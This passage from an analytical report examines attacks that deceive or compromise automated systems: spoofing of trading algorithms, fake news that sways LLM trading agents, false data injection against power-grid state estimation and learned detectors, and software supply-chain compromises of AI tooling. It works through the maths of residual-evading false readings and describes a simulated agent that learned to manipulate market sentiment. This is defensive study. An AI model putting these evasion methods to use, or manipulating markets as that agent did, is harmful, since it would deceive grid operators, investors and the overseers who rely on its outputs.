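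The published accounts of these cases suggest that the criminals worked for money. None ties the fraud to a state, and in the Shanghai case the state was the victim. Group-IB attributes GoldPickaxe to a Chinese-speaking group it calls GoldFactory, partly because of Chinese text in the malware, but that text doesn't show who the group works for. BGD e-GOV CIRT describes GoldFactory as distinct from state hacking groups and motivated by financial fraud.

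North Korea comes closest to an exception. Fortune (2025), citing cybersecurity experts, reports that North Korean IT workers use deepfake identities to get jobs at technology companies and send their earnings home. This identity fraud benefits a state, but a deepfake that fools a recruiter on a video call has deceived a person, not a model. Getting the same face past an employer's automated identity check would deceive a model, but showing that this had happened would require evidence about the check as well as the false identity.

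## False signals aimed at trading algorithms

Unlike an identity check, which is designed to accept only one person's face, a trading program has to use information from strangers, because prices depend on what other people want to buy and sell and on the news they read. Anyone with a brokerage or social media account can change that information, usually legally.

### How a program reads the market

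An exchange keeps an order book for each product, a list of the open orders to buy (bids) and to sell (offers). If the highest bid is €99.99 and the lowest offer is €100.01, a trade happens when somebody accepts one of them. The book also contains orders at less attractive prices, which their owners can cancel at any time before a trade.

Some trading programs use the waiting orders to predict where the price will go. A simple measure is the imbalance:

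imbalance = (bids − offers) / (bids + offers)

The order-book imbalance runs from −1, when there are only offers, to 1, when there are only bids. A programmer might write a rule to sell whenever it drops below −0.5, expecting the many waiting sellers to push the price down. A machine-learning model would instead learn from past order books how the imbalance and other quantities relate to the next price change.

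Other programs trade on news. *Tweet Retreat* (Gandel, 2013) describes services from Dow Jones and Thomson Reuters that tagged individual words in articles and gave each a sentiment score. Trading programs then added up the scores. If "explosion" scored −3 and "injured" −2, a headline with both words would score −5, whether or not it was true. Newer programs pass the whole text to a language model.

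A pension fund's real order to sell 2,000 units also lowers the imbalance, and the fund may cancel it if it changes its mind. To prove spoofing, regulators have to show that a trader intended to cancel from the outset, according to *Spoofing Enforcement Cases and Steps to Protect Your Firm*, a guide from the consultancy Patomak. US law explicitly bans spoofing in futures markets. For shares, regulators rely on general rules against fraud and manipulation.

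### Spoofing with 2,000 fake offers

Suppose an order book contains bids for 500 units and offers of 500, so the imbalance is 0. A spoofer who wants to buy cheaply adds offers of 2,000 units, a few price steps above the best offer. The imbalance becomes

(500 − 2,500) / (500 + 2,500) = −0.67

The program treats the spoofer's fake offers as selling pressure and sells, and the price falls from €100 to €99.90. The spoofer buys 300 units at the lower price and cancels the fake offers. If the price then returns to €100, he has made €30 before fees.

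If a real buyer accepts the fake offers first, the spoofer has sold 2,000 units that he may not own, and every 10-cent rise in the price costs him €200. He keeps the offers away from the best price to reduce this risk. A program could therefore count distant offers at, say, a quarter of their size. The imbalance would then be only −0.33, and the spoofer would need 8,000 fake units to get it back to −0.67. But genuine large sellers also place orders at those prices, and the program would give those orders less weight too.

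*Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2025) puts the time frame of spoofing at milliseconds to seconds. A program could guard against spoofing by ignoring very new orders, but some spoofers leave their orders in place longer.

### Navinder Sarao and the flash crash

In April 2015, the US futures regulator, the CFTC (2015), accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from a house near London's Heathrow Airport, of manipulating E-mini futures, contracts whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. It alleged that he had modified ordinary trading software to place four to six very large sell orders, one price step apart, and to move them with the price so that they stayed at least three or four steps from the best offer.

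On 6 May 2010, the price of these futures plunged, US shares followed, and both largely recovered within minutes. CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) describes what Sarao did that day. His program ran for more than four hours and 25 minutes in total and changed its orders over 81,000 times, but only 81 contracts traded. Before he cancelled them, the orders were worth roughly $170 million to $200 million and made up 20 to 29 per cent of all offers in the book. If genuine bids and offers had been equal, his orders would have moved the imbalance to between −0.11 and −0.17, a much smaller shift than in the worked example.

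Sarao admitted these findings in November 2016, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. He also pleaded guilty to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud. The Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) reports that he received a year of home detention, after he had spent four months in jail and given the US government "extraordinary cooperation".

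The CFTC argues that Sarao's orders contributed to the crash by adding to an extreme imbalance that helped drain the market of willing buyers. *The Flash Crash*, a study by two professors and Joseph Grundfest, a former commissioner at the US securities regulator, examines the order book millisecond by millisecond and considers it "highly unlikely" that Sarao's orders could have caused the crash. According to Lofchie's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*, the study instead blames market conditions that day and one large sell order, carried out in a particularly disruptive way. Another paper called *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2017), describes a large automated selling program in the same futures.

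These positions are compatible, because contributing to a crash is a weaker claim than causing it. The CFTC alleged that Sarao used his program on more than 400 trading days, so the program wasn't enough to cause a flash crash by itself. But its orders made up at least a fifth of all offers, which is a lot in a market that is running out of buyers. *Man Facing 380 Years in Jail Probably Didn’t Cause the Flash Crash* (Gandel, 2016) quotes Eric Hunsader of the market research firm Nanex, who called Sarao "a pinch of salt" in the recipe. Sarao's admission doesn't settle how much he contributed, because it concerns the imbalance, not the whole crash, and he made it while resolving cases in which he had faced a maximum of 380 years in prison.

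### The Associated Press tweet

At 1:07 p.m. New York time on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to falsely report two explosions at the White House and an injury to President Obama. The S&P 500 fell 0.9 per cent, according to The Week. Miedema, in *Speed traders eyed after Twitter hack attack*, puts the drop in the companies' combined market value at $136.5 billion. The market soon recovered, so investors who held their shares had no lasting losses. Carrier Management (2013) reports that prices were already rising by 1:11 p.m., when the analytics firm Dataminr warned its clients that the account had probably been hacked.

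Many in the market blamed automated trading. But Hunsader found that high-frequency trading firms first reacted 15 seconds after the tweet, whereas most trading programs respond within milliseconds. He therefore thinks people made the first trades and programs joined in once prices were falling. His explanation is plausible, but the delay doesn't prove it, since a program that waited for a second source might also take 15 seconds.

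Trading programs probably made the fall worse. Hunsader says that 20 per cent of the market's trading volume disappeared in 20 seconds. Carrier Management also mentions stop-loss orders, which sell automatically when a price falls to a chosen level, and trading firms that withdrew their bids. Stop-loss orders respond only to price, so automated selling doesn't show that software traded on the tweet itself. *Social Media, Financial Algorithms and the Hack Crash* warns that causes are hard to establish because everything happened so fast and firms keep their algorithms secret.

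In March 2016, US prosecutors charged Ahmad Umar Agha and Firas Dardar over a hacking campaign that included the tweet. The charges included a terrorism hoax but not market manipulation. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Hacking Conspiracy Charges Unsealed Against Members of Syrian Electronic Army* describes them as current or former members of that group, which publicly claims to hack in support of Bashar al-Assad's government. The authorities believed at the time that both men were in Syria. A grand jury indicted them on 11 counts in May 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Members of Syrian Electronic Army Indicted for Conspiracy*.

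### The Pentagon image

A fake photograph of an explosion near the Pentagon spread on social media on 22 May 2023. The S&P 500 fell by about 0.3 per cent and quickly rebounded. Bloomberg Law's *Fake AI Photo of Pentagon Blast Went Viral, Tripped Stocks* (2023) calls this possibly the first case of an AI-generated image moving the market. According to Michigan Public (2023), an account posing as Bloomberg News helped to spread the photograph and had a blue check mark, which anyone could by then buy from Twitter. Russia's RT also repeated the claim.

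The OECD incident database entry *AI-Generated Fake Pentagon Explosion Image Triggers Stock Market Crash* (2023) overstates the fall by calling it a crash. The market fell by about 0.3 per cent, roughly a third of the 2013 fall, and it often moves that much on an ordinary morning. The timing suggests that the image caused the fall. But Dogwood, a Virginia news site, says that investment websites popular with day traders repeated the false claims, so people rather than algorithms may well have done the selling. The OECD counts the episode as an AI incident because AI made the picture, which makes it an attack using AI but not necessarily an attack on an AI system.

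### Whether these were attacks on AI

A stop-loss order and a program that sells whenever the imbalance drops below −0.5 both follow fixed rules, so neither is a model. Spoofing doesn't require a computer. Peterson (2015) notes in *More on "Flash Crash, or Flash in a Pan?"* that traders also spoofed in the old trading pits, where they had to deceive other people.

The AI Incident Database nevertheless includes a report on Sarao. There is a case for including it, because spoofing an automated trader is much like evading a bank's fraud-detection model, whether the system learned its rule or a programmer wrote it.

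The difference between a fixed rule and a learned model matters more to the system's owner. Anyone can read a fixed rule and see that it gives too much weight to distant orders. The same weakness may be hard to find among a learned model's thousands of parameters. Retraining could, however, teach the model that certain large offers tend to be withdrawn before anyone accepts them. But if prices fell each time fake offers appeared, those records would instead teach it that such offers predict a fall, and the spoofer would have corrupted its training data without meaning to.

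Sarao's spoofing seems best classified as a documented attack on a market full of automated traders, but not as a documented attack on AI. The AP tweet deceived people and may have deceived programs, but the evidence doesn't show whether any of those programs used learned models.

### Fake news for trading agents

Zeng and colleagues list studies in which researchers attacked learned trading models directly by making small changes to their inputs. In some studies, the changes were prepared on a surrogate model. Some also give the attacker a liquidity budget, which limits how much he can trade. This makes the test more realistic, because an attacker has to place orders and might lose money on each one.

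Publishing a false story is cheaper. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) tested a trading agent built on GPT-4o-mini, an older low-cost model from OpenAI, using market data and news about 15 US stocks. Adding an invented news item changed the agent's order in 62 per cent of runs, while prompt injection succeeded in only 14 per cent. Two short items, one about a chief executive's arrest and one about a finance chief who admitted inflating revenue, worked on every stock in every run.

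The arrest story's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when the researchers removed either the named source or the urgent phrasing, although they tested this on only one stock. The agent had no way to verify the claim and seems to have relied on signs of credibility that an attacker can easily fake.

An attack counts as a success here if it changes the order in any way, including cancelling a purchase. This measure could overstate the attacker's control, but in a separate test with fake events, 87 per cent of the changed orders went in the intended direction. Newer models were also vulnerable. GPT-5 changed its decision in 45 per cent of the tests with five of the strongest items. When the researchers mixed other fake items into the feed as ordinary headlines, four models from three companies changed their decisions in 46 to 72 per cent of trials.

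The experiment's main weakness is that nobody denies the false story. Wang and Saxena added up to 240 other headlines without weakening the attack, but these were general market news, and none contradicted the story. In the AP case, a warning went out within four minutes. The agent in Wang and Saxena's trading simulation bought and sold at the next market open. By then, a real company would probably have denied that its chief executive was under arrest.

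### Who makes money

The simulated investor had $10,000 and could borrow another $10,000. Each fake item that urged buying made the agent commit about $16,000. Over two months, a sustained campaign of such items left the account $1,309 better off on average than with no attack, mostly because of large gains on one stock. A campaign that urged selling cost the investor $309 on average. A single fake item made little difference.

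To profit, the attacker would have to trade ahead of the agents, but Wang and Saxena assume he has neither the capital nor the brokerage account to do so. Their simulation also leaves out the effect of the agents' orders on the price. They separately estimate that each agent would lose $5 to $20 by getting a worse price than expected, which they treat as an upper limit for the large and mid-sized companies in the simulation.

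If each agent placed $16,000 in orders, more than 10,000 would have to react to match the value of Sarao's fake orders on the day of the crash. Far fewer might be enough to move a small company's share price. The study does not establish how many agents an attacker would need to make a profit. Such agents are no longer confined to laboratories, since the retail broker Robinhood now lets customers connect outside AI agents to their accounts.

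Other estimates of the damage also come from simulations. Wang and Saxena summarise a study by Rizvani and colleagues in which one day of headlines with hidden text and lookalike characters lowered a trading system's annual return by up to 17.7 percentage points. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, simulated a learning agent that could trade and also post on a social media feed that other traders read. The agent learned to increase its profit by manipulating the sentiment of its posts.

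Wang and Saxena cut the attack's success rate from 75 to 9 per cent by having three analyst agents report to a fourth, which summarised their views for the trader. When three analysts debated each other instead, the rate was still 74 per cent because they agreed on the false story. An owner could also require confirmation from an independent source or limit how much an agent may trade on one unconfirmed report. Waiting four minutes would have kept a trader from selling on the AP hoax, but when the news is true, the same wait means selling after everyone else.

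### Spoofing cases in 2026

US authorities continue to bring spoofing cases. In May 2026, the CFTC settled with a trader over about 50 alleged instances in US Treasury futures in 2019, according to Orrick's *CFTC fines trader $200K for alleged ‘spoofing’ in Treasury futures market* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *New York Trader to Pay CFTC $200,000 Over Alleged Spoofing* (2026) reports that the trader, Sidney Lebental, neither admitted nor denied the allegations.

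In June, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2026) filed a settled case against Mingran Wang, a Californian day trader. The SEC alleges that he made more than $1.3 million by spoofing over 150 thinly traded securities that represent foreign shares. Spoofing is easier in such markets because there are few genuine orders to outweigh the fake ones. By contrast, the 2,000 fake offers from the worked example would move the imbalance only to −0.02 in a book with 50,000 units on each side.

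In another 2026 case, the SEC alleges that a trader named Cerisano placed fake orders through "helper" accounts and made his profitable trades through a "winner" account at a different broker. No single broker could see the whole scheme, so even a well-trained model that looks for spoofing in one broker's records would have only part of the evidence.

These spoofing cases provide little evidence about attacks on AI, because the authorities have to prove the spoofer's intent but don't have to show what kind of program he fooled. The CFTC closed about half of its open enforcement matters in 2025 as it narrowed its priorities, according to the law firm Paul, Weiss. A drop in cases would therefore not necessarily mean less spoofing.

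## False sensor data in power grids and industrial control

The control centre of a power grid relies on its own meters, while a trading program has to act on information from strangers. To mislead the control centre, an attacker has to tamper with the meters or with the network that carries their readings. Meters also break on their own, so engineers have worked on ways to catch bad readings since at least 1970. These methods are good at detecting broken equipment but much less effective against an attacker who understands them.

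### How a control centre checks its meters

Every meter is slightly wrong, so a control centre uses software to find the state of the network that best fits all the readings together. Engineers call this state estimation. In its simplest form, it assumes that

z = Hx + e

where z is the list of m meter readings and x is the true state, a list of n unknown quantities. H is a table of numbers giving the relation between each reading and the state, which follows from the layout of the grid and the electrical properties of its lines. The last term, e, is the meters' random error, or noise. A grid normally has more meters than unknowns, and the extra ones make it possible to check the rest.

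Suppose a substation sends power down two identical lines. Each line carries x megawatts, so a meter on either line should read x, and a third meter that measures the total should read 2x. H is then the column (1, 1, 2). If the meters read (10, 10, 20) and are equally accurate, the software chooses the estimate x̂ that makes the sum of the squared gaps between z and Hx̂ as small as possible:

x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz = (1 × 10 + 1 × 10 + 2 × 20) / (1² + 1² + 2²) = 60 / 6 = 10

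The gaps that remain, z − Hx̂, are the residual. To measure its size, ‖z − Hx̂‖, the software squares the gaps, adds them up and takes the square root. It raises an alarm if the result exceeds a limit, τ. The residual in this example is zero, but noise keeps real readings from fitting perfectly. If each meter's error has a standard deviation of 0.2 megawatts, a limit of 0.49 causes a false alarm in about one check in twenty.

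Now suppose a fault makes the first meter read 11. The estimate rises to 61 / 6, or about 10.17, and the residual rises to about 0.91, so the alarm goes off. The gap is largest at the first meter, so the software can drop that reading and use the other two, which brings the estimate back to 10.

### False readings that leave no residual

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that an attacker can get past this check, a result they had first presented in 2009. The attacker picks any error c that he wants in the estimate and adds a = Hc to the readings. The software then calculates

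new estimate = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

The estimate moves by exactly c, but the residual does not change, so the false readings pass the check if the original readings did. The proof also holds when the software gives more weight to more accurate meters.

With c = 1, the attacker adds (1, 1, 2) and the meters read (11, 11, 22). The estimate becomes 66 / 6 = 11, with no residual. No check of these three numbers alone could detect the attack, because accurate meters would give the same readings if each line carried 11 megawatts.

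| What the attacker adds | Readings | Estimate | Residual | Alarm at 0.49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (10, 10, 20) | 10 | 0 | No |
| 1 to each line and 2 to the total | (11, 11, 22) | 11 | 0 | No |
| 1 to one line | (11, 10, 20) | 10.17 | 0.91 | Yes |
| 0.8 to the total | (10, 10, 20.8) | 10.27 | 0.46 | No |

In the last row, the attacker alters only one meter and stays within the tolerance for noise. Liu and colleagues call this a generalised attack. In their simulations, it could still introduce errors when the exact version was impossible, and it affected large networks more than small ones.

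Control-room staff use the estimates to predict what would happen if a line or generator failed. If each line in the example can safely carry 10.5 megawatts, a false estimate of 11 might lead them to cut a harmless flow. An attacker could do more damage with c = −1, which would make a real flow of 11 look like 10 and hide the overload. But Liu and colleagues caution that the harm depends on how the control centre uses the estimate, and that experienced operators may notice something is wrong.

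### What the attacker must know and control

The attacker has to know H, which changes whenever the operator switches equipment off for maintenance or a line fails. Suppose the second line is out of service and the first carries all 20 megawatts. The correct readings are (20, 0, 20), and H is now (1, 0, 1). An attacker who doesn't know that H has changed and adds (1, 1, 2) produces (21, 1, 22). The best estimate is then 21.5, with a residual of about 1.22, so the alarm goes off. Liu and colleagues note that power companies normally keep the current layout inside their control centres, so it is hard to get.

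The attacker also has to control enough meters. In the example he needs all three, because he must raise their readings by c, c and 2c. If the operator protects any one meter, the attacker can't change its reading, so c has to be zero and the exact attack is impossible.

Larger networks give the attacker more choice. Liu and colleagues simulated attacks on a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters. To put a chosen error into one part of the estimate, the attacker had to falsify only 10 meters in most cases, because each reading depends on only a few nearby parts of the grid. An attacker who didn't care which error resulted needed only four, and an ordinary PC took about 110 milliseconds to find a suitable set of false readings.

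Defending against these attacks is harder than carrying them out. Liu and colleagues proved that in a grid with m meters and n unknown state variables, an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an attack that leaves no residual. To rule out every such attack, the operator must protect at least n meters whose readings alone determine the whole state. The test network has roughly one unknown per node, so the operator would need to protect about 300 meters. Protecting fewer can still help if they cover the places where a false estimate would do the most harm.

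These results use a linear approximation, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge becomes inaccurate for large grids. In a more realistic model of alternating current, the readings are z = h(x) + e, where h is nonlinear. The attacker can instead add h(x̂ + c) − h(x̂) to the readings. If the software then estimates the state as x̂ + c, the residual is again unchanged. The false readings now depend on the grid's current state, so the attacker needs to know more about it.

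Later research has reduced what an attacker needs to know. *Targeted False Data Injection Attacks Against AC State Estimation Without Network Parameters* (2021) describes an attack on nonlinear state estimation that doesn't require knowing the electrical properties of the lines. In *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection*, Xiao and Weng (2026) use data to construct false readings that obey the physics of alternating current, and show that residual checks may fail to distinguish them from normal readings. They conclude that operators need other defences alongside residual checks.

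### Learned detectors and forecasts

False data injection against a residual check isn't an attack on AI, because H comes from physics and the layout of the grid rather than from training. It becomes one if the operator also uses a model that has learned what normal readings look like. The attacker's readings then have to satisfy two conditions:

a = Hc and f(z + a) < t

where f is the model's anomaly score and t is the score at which it raises an alarm. The second condition makes this a form of evasion.

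A forecaster could catch the attack in the worked example. Suppose it predicts 10 megawatts per line for the next reading, with a typical error of 0.3, and the operator investigates any estimate more than 0.9 from the forecast. An estimate of 11 has no residual, but the operator would investigate it because it is 1 megawatt from the forecast. To avoid investigation, the attacker would have to introduce a smaller error.

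The attacker could also raise the false value slowly. If the forecaster only predicts that the next reading will be close to the last one, he can add 0.2 at a time and reach 11 in five steps without triggering an alarm. A forecaster that uses the weather and the time of day is harder to fool this way. But if the operator later retrains it on the false readings, the attack becomes data poisoning, and the readings it treats as normal can gradually rise, like the fraud detector's threshold.

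An attacker may target the demand forecast itself. For example, a model might predict the next hour's demand as 0.7 times current demand plus 0.3 times demand at that hour yesterday. If both are 1,000 megawatts, the forecast is 1,000. An attacker who raises the current reading to 1,100 raises the forecast to 1,070, and the operator may schedule 70 megawatts more than needed. The attacker has only given a working model a false input, without disguising anything from a detector.

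Like a fraud detector, a learned grid detector raises false alarms, for instance during a storm or when a factory closes early. If it checks the grid once a minute and raises a false alarm on 0.1 per cent of checks, staff would see roughly 5,000 false alarms in a decade, and perhaps one real attack. Xiao and Weng argue convincingly for extra defences, but their result concerns residual checks and doesn't show how well a learned detector would do instead.

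### Where industrial operators use AI

How much these attacks matter depends on which AI systems operators have installed. The best official overview is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US agency CISA and eight other agencies, representing seven countries in total. Operational technology is the equipment and software that monitor or control physical processes. The table groups the agencies' examples by where the AI runs. The last column gives this report's inference about what false readings could do there.

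| Where the AI runs | Examples of its use | Possible effect of false readings |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers beside the machinery | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep the process in a safe state | A wrong automatic response, or none |
| Control-room systems | Models that spot early signs of equipment trouble and alert staff | A hidden fault or a false alarm |
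| Site-wide monitoring | Models that predict maintenance needs or recommend actions to operators | A missed repair or a bad recommendation |
| Business networks | Language models and agents that improve workflows, and models that look for security threats | Poor planning or a missed intrusion |

The agencies describe these as "established and potential" uses but give no figures for how many power stations use a learned model or how often one acts without a person's approval. They say that some modern controllers run small models and that suppliers increasingly build AI into their devices, including models that predict changes in a grid's frequency. An operator may therefore acquire a model by buying new equipment, and the agencies advise asking suppliers exactly what AI their products contain.

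They also warn that attackers could manipulate the data, models or software to bypass safety measures. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, and to keep a way to return to conventional automation or manual operation. They say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". If operators follow this advice, a model's incorrect response to a false reading should still have to pass a check by a person or a fixed safety limit.

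In one of the agencies' examples, a fictional company wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. The risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. An attacker would probably prefer the opposite mistake, in which false readings hide the wear and the generator fails in use. The agencies' general advice to check AI outputs against other sensors would help with both mistakes.

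AI projects can also make ordinary false data injection easier. The agencies warn that collecting sensor data in one place helps attackers plan more targeted damage, and they list network diagrams among the data most worth protecting. These diagrams could help an attacker work out H, and a power company that sends them to an AI supplier creates another copy that an attacker could steal.

### Stuxnet's recorded readings

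Stuxnet, a malicious program that security researchers discovered in 2010, is the best-known real attack involving false readings. Researchers found that it had targeted centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz by interfering with the controllers that ran them. It also recorded readings from normal operation and replayed them during the attack, so that staff would not notice anything wrong.

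An attacker can replay old readings without knowing H. In the worked example, he could record the genuine, noisy readings (10.1, 9.8, 20.1) and send them again while the true flow rose to 15. The residual would be about 0.24, the same as when the meters first produced these readings. He would need to control every reading in the check, since data from even one live meter would not fit the recording.

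A learned detector that examined one set of readings at a time would probably miss the replay too, because the readings are normal. One that examined longer periods might detect that the noise repeated exactly. Staff could also make a small, harmless change to the process and see whether the readings changed, or compare them with those from an instrument on a separate network.

Stuxnet is a documented case of false data injection in the broad sense, but not of an attack on AI. Its false readings deceived the people and conventional software monitoring the controllers, which followed fixed programs, so it didn't have to fool a learned model.

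### The Norwegian dam

In April 2025, intruders held a water valve fully open for four hours at the Lake Risevatnet dam in western Norway. heise online's *Cyberattack* reports that they used a weak password to enter a control panel that was easy to reach over the web. The owner noticed on 7 April and told the authorities three days later, according to ThaiCERT's *Hackers Breach Norwegian Dam, Open Water Valves for 4 Hours* (2025).

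Hackread's *Norwegian Dam Valve Forced Open for Hours in Cyberattack* reports that the valve released an extra 497 litres per second, or about 7.2 million litres over four hours. The flow barely exceeded the minimum the dam had to release, and the riverbed could take up to 20,000 litres per second. Insurance Journal's *Norway Spy Chief Blames Russian Hackers for Dam Sabotage in April* (2025) reports that the attack injured nobody. It also didn't threaten the electricity supply, since the dam isn't used to generate power, according to Hackread's *Norway Blames Pro-Russian Hackers for Dam Cyberattack*.

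The intruders sent the valve a real command, and it opened. These accounts don't describe any false sensor readings or any learned model, so they document an attack on infrastructure but not on AI. An anomaly detector might not have helped much, because the flow was so close to normal. A stronger password and a simple alarm for valves that open without an order from staff would have been more useful.

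### The attack on Polish energy sites

The much larger attack on Poland on 29 December 2025 hit at least 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company and a plant that supplies heat to nearly half a million customers, according to CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report*. CERT Polska, one of Poland's national cybersecurity teams, blamed a threat cluster linked to Russia's Federal Security Service, while the security companies ESET and Dragos pointed to a different group, as The Hacker News (2026) reports.

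The intruders entered the farms' networks through firewalls that accepted remote logins from the internet without a second form of identification. They then damaged the controllers that carry readings and commands between each farm and the grid operator, many of which still had the manufacturer's default password. The intruders installed corrupted software on some controllers, which made them restart endlessly, and deleted the system files on others. The grid operators lost contact with the farms, but the farms kept generating electricity. CERT Polska says that even losing all 30 farms would not have made the Polish grid unstable.

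Missing readings are usually less deceptive than false ones, because the operator can see that a farm has stopped reporting. But they can make later deception easier. If two of the three meters in the worked example stop reporting, one reading remains for one unknown. The residual is then always zero, so an attacker could set the last meter to any value without changing it. CERT Polska doesn't report that the intruders tried anything like this.

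The intruders had been stealing information from the large heat plant for months before they tried to erase its computers. Security software on the machines detected the destructive program and blocked it. Such software often includes machine-learning models, so this is probably where the intruders were most likely to have encountered one. If the software did include a model, the destructive program didn't fool it.

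A smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 people, fared worse. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* traces the intrusion to one of the wind farms. The farm's mobile router was on the grid operator's private network, where a configuration mistake let any device contact any other. The intruders found a controller at the heat plant that still had its default password, and used that controller to enter the plant's own network. They explored the plant's network for about a week. On 29 December, they put other controllers into stop mode and set passwords to keep staff from restarting them. The steam turbine and a water-treatment system shut down.

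Staff restored the controllers from backups, and customers didn't lose heat or electricity. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026), which summarizes the same findings, says this was the first known real-world attack to use a private mobile network in this way. It also says the configuration mistake was common in Poland.

CERT Polska's accounts of the farms and the smaller plant mention neither false sensor readings nor a learned model. The intruders could command the controllers directly, so they did not need to trick a model into making a bad decision. False readings are more useful when the damage takes time and staff would otherwise step in, as at Natanz.

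The smaller plant also shows how easily people can mistake an attack for an accident. Contractors were doing maintenance that morning, so the company first blamed their engineers and reported the shutdown only for information. CERT Polska investigated because it knew about the other attacks, and needed more than three months to reconstruct what had happened. Resetting the controllers had shortened the outage but deleted their logs. If an attacker had used false readings to make a learned model shut down the turbine, investigators would have needed a record of the model's inputs and decisions. CISA and its partners recommend keeping such records. The records would have to be stored where neither an intruder nor someone making a hurried repair could erase them.

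## Compromise of the code that AI systems run on

At the Polish energy sites, the intruders could replace the controllers' software, so they didn't need to deceive it. AI systems have the same weakness, because ordinary programs load the model, feed it inputs and pass on its answers. Code compromise means tampering with those programs, the packages they use or the model file. In 2026, criminals and at least one state-linked group tampered with widely used software, and the victims included several AI companies.

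### What a fraud detector runs on

A bank probably writes only a small part of the software around its fraud detector. Much of the rest comes from packages, ready-made code that developers publish for others to use. Python packages mostly come from a public registry called PyPI, and JavaScript packages from one called npm.

Packages also use other packages. If the detector uses ten directly and each of those uses five more, the bank runs code from 60 packages, most of which nobody at the bank chose. Suppose each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a malicious release that reaches the bank. If these chances are independent, the chance of at least one such release in a year is

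1 − 0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.058

or nearly 6 per cent. In practice, malicious releases tend to come in clusters, because a thief who breaks into one project often finds keys to others.

A build system assembles all this code into a finished program whenever a developer changes something. Many projects use GitHub Actions, which is run by the code-hosting site GitHub. The build system needs keys to fetch private code and publish the result, so an attacker who gets into it may find them all in one place.

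The trained model is a file too, and opening it can be dangerous. Some formats, including Python's widely used pickle format, store the model's parameters along with instructions for rebuilding the model in memory. Those instructions can start other programs, so a malicious file can run an attacker's code before the model makes any predictions. Sites such as Hugging Face let people share models with strangers. *Batten Down Your Packages* (Vanderlee and Carrera of Google, 2026) mentions several documented cases of attackers planting malicious material on open-source AI sites. A bank can insist on formats that hold only numbers, but the numbers themselves could still contain a backdoor.

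Attackers can also compromise agents through add-ons. In February 2026, researchers at the malware-scanning service VirusTotal reported malicious add-ons, or "skills", for the open-source agent OpenClaw, according to Google Threat Intelligence Group. The skills contained hidden routines for running unauthorised code on the user's computer. OpenClaw's public marketplace now scans every skill published there.

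Access tokens held by suppliers create a further risk. These tokens let a supplier's software into a customer's account with another service, such as a sales database, and a thief can often use them without a password until someone cancels them. In 2025, thieves stole tokens from Drift, a chat product sold by Salesloft. A thief who only wants the data that such a product can reach doesn't have to attack its model.

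### How one stolen password spreads

Suppose a thief gets the password that a developer uses to publish an npm package. He releases a new version that works just like the old one but also searches the computer for access keys and sends them to him. Many build systems install new versions automatically, so his code may soon be running at companies he did not target. If some of the stolen keys can publish other packages, he infects those as well. Malware that infects other packages without his help is called a worm.

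In March 2026, an attacker used one npm publisher's stolen credentials to spread a worm to nearly 50 packages, according to iTnews' *"CanisterWorm" supply chain malware attacks npm*. An updated version of the worm carried only a harmless test string, which suggests that the attacker was testing whether it could spread before adding harmful code.

In 2020, Russian spies reached customers of the software company SolarWinds through its software. Vanderlee and Carrera explain that attacks through open-source packages typically need much less planning than this kind of attack, though defenders often discover them much sooner. They cite figures from the Open Source Security Foundation showing that the number of malicious packages found rose by 1,444 per cent from 2024 to 2025. Better scanning may account for some of the rise.

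### LiteLLM and the scanner

LiteLLM is a Python package that connects a company's software to language models from different suppliers. It needs an API key for each supplier, so an attacker who compromises it could steal several at once.

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a tool developers use to scan their software for security flaws. Akamai's *The Telnyx SDK on PyPI Compromise* reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP stole a Trivy access token through a badly configured build process. About three weeks later, the group used the token to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version labels of a ready-made Trivy step that other projects include in their builds. This became public on 19 March 2026. Any project whose build system ran the step during the attack may have had its keys stolen.

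On 24 March, TeamPCP published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, reportedly using credentials from LiteLLM's build system. Engineer Callum McMahon discovered them and worked with PyPI to quarantine the package the same day, according to the SANS Internet Storm Center. Three days later, the group published a malicious version of Telnyx, a package for a communications service.

Google Threat Intelligence Group reports that TeamPCP took cloud and GitHub keys from build systems in this campaign and made money from them through ransomware and extortion groups. Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, handled many cases, but Google doesn't say how many began with LiteLLM rather than Trivy or another product. Vanderlee and Carrera report that TeamPCP also tried to move from compromised AI software into the rest of victims' networks. Google warned that, by its estimate, hundreds of thousands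 of stolen secrets might be circulating after the March attacks.

### Axios and OpenAI's certificates

Axios is a package that JavaScript programs use to fetch data over the web. Many AI companies' programs depend on it directly or indirectly, though it isn't AI software itself. On 31 March 2026, attackers whom Google links to North Korea used a maintainer's account to publish two malicious versions. Help Net Security's *North Korean hackers linked to Axios npm supply chain compromise* reports that these versions installed another package, which ran a script to download malware for controlling the computer remotely.

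The malicious versions stayed on npm for less than three hours. Axios has over 100 million downloads a week, which is about

100,000,000 × 3 / 168 ≈ 1.8 million

in an average three-hour period. The number of infected computers was probably much lower, because some of those downloads would have been older versions and build systems fetch the same package repeatedly. Vanderlee and Carrera say Google helped affected customers in at least 15 industries and 13 countries.

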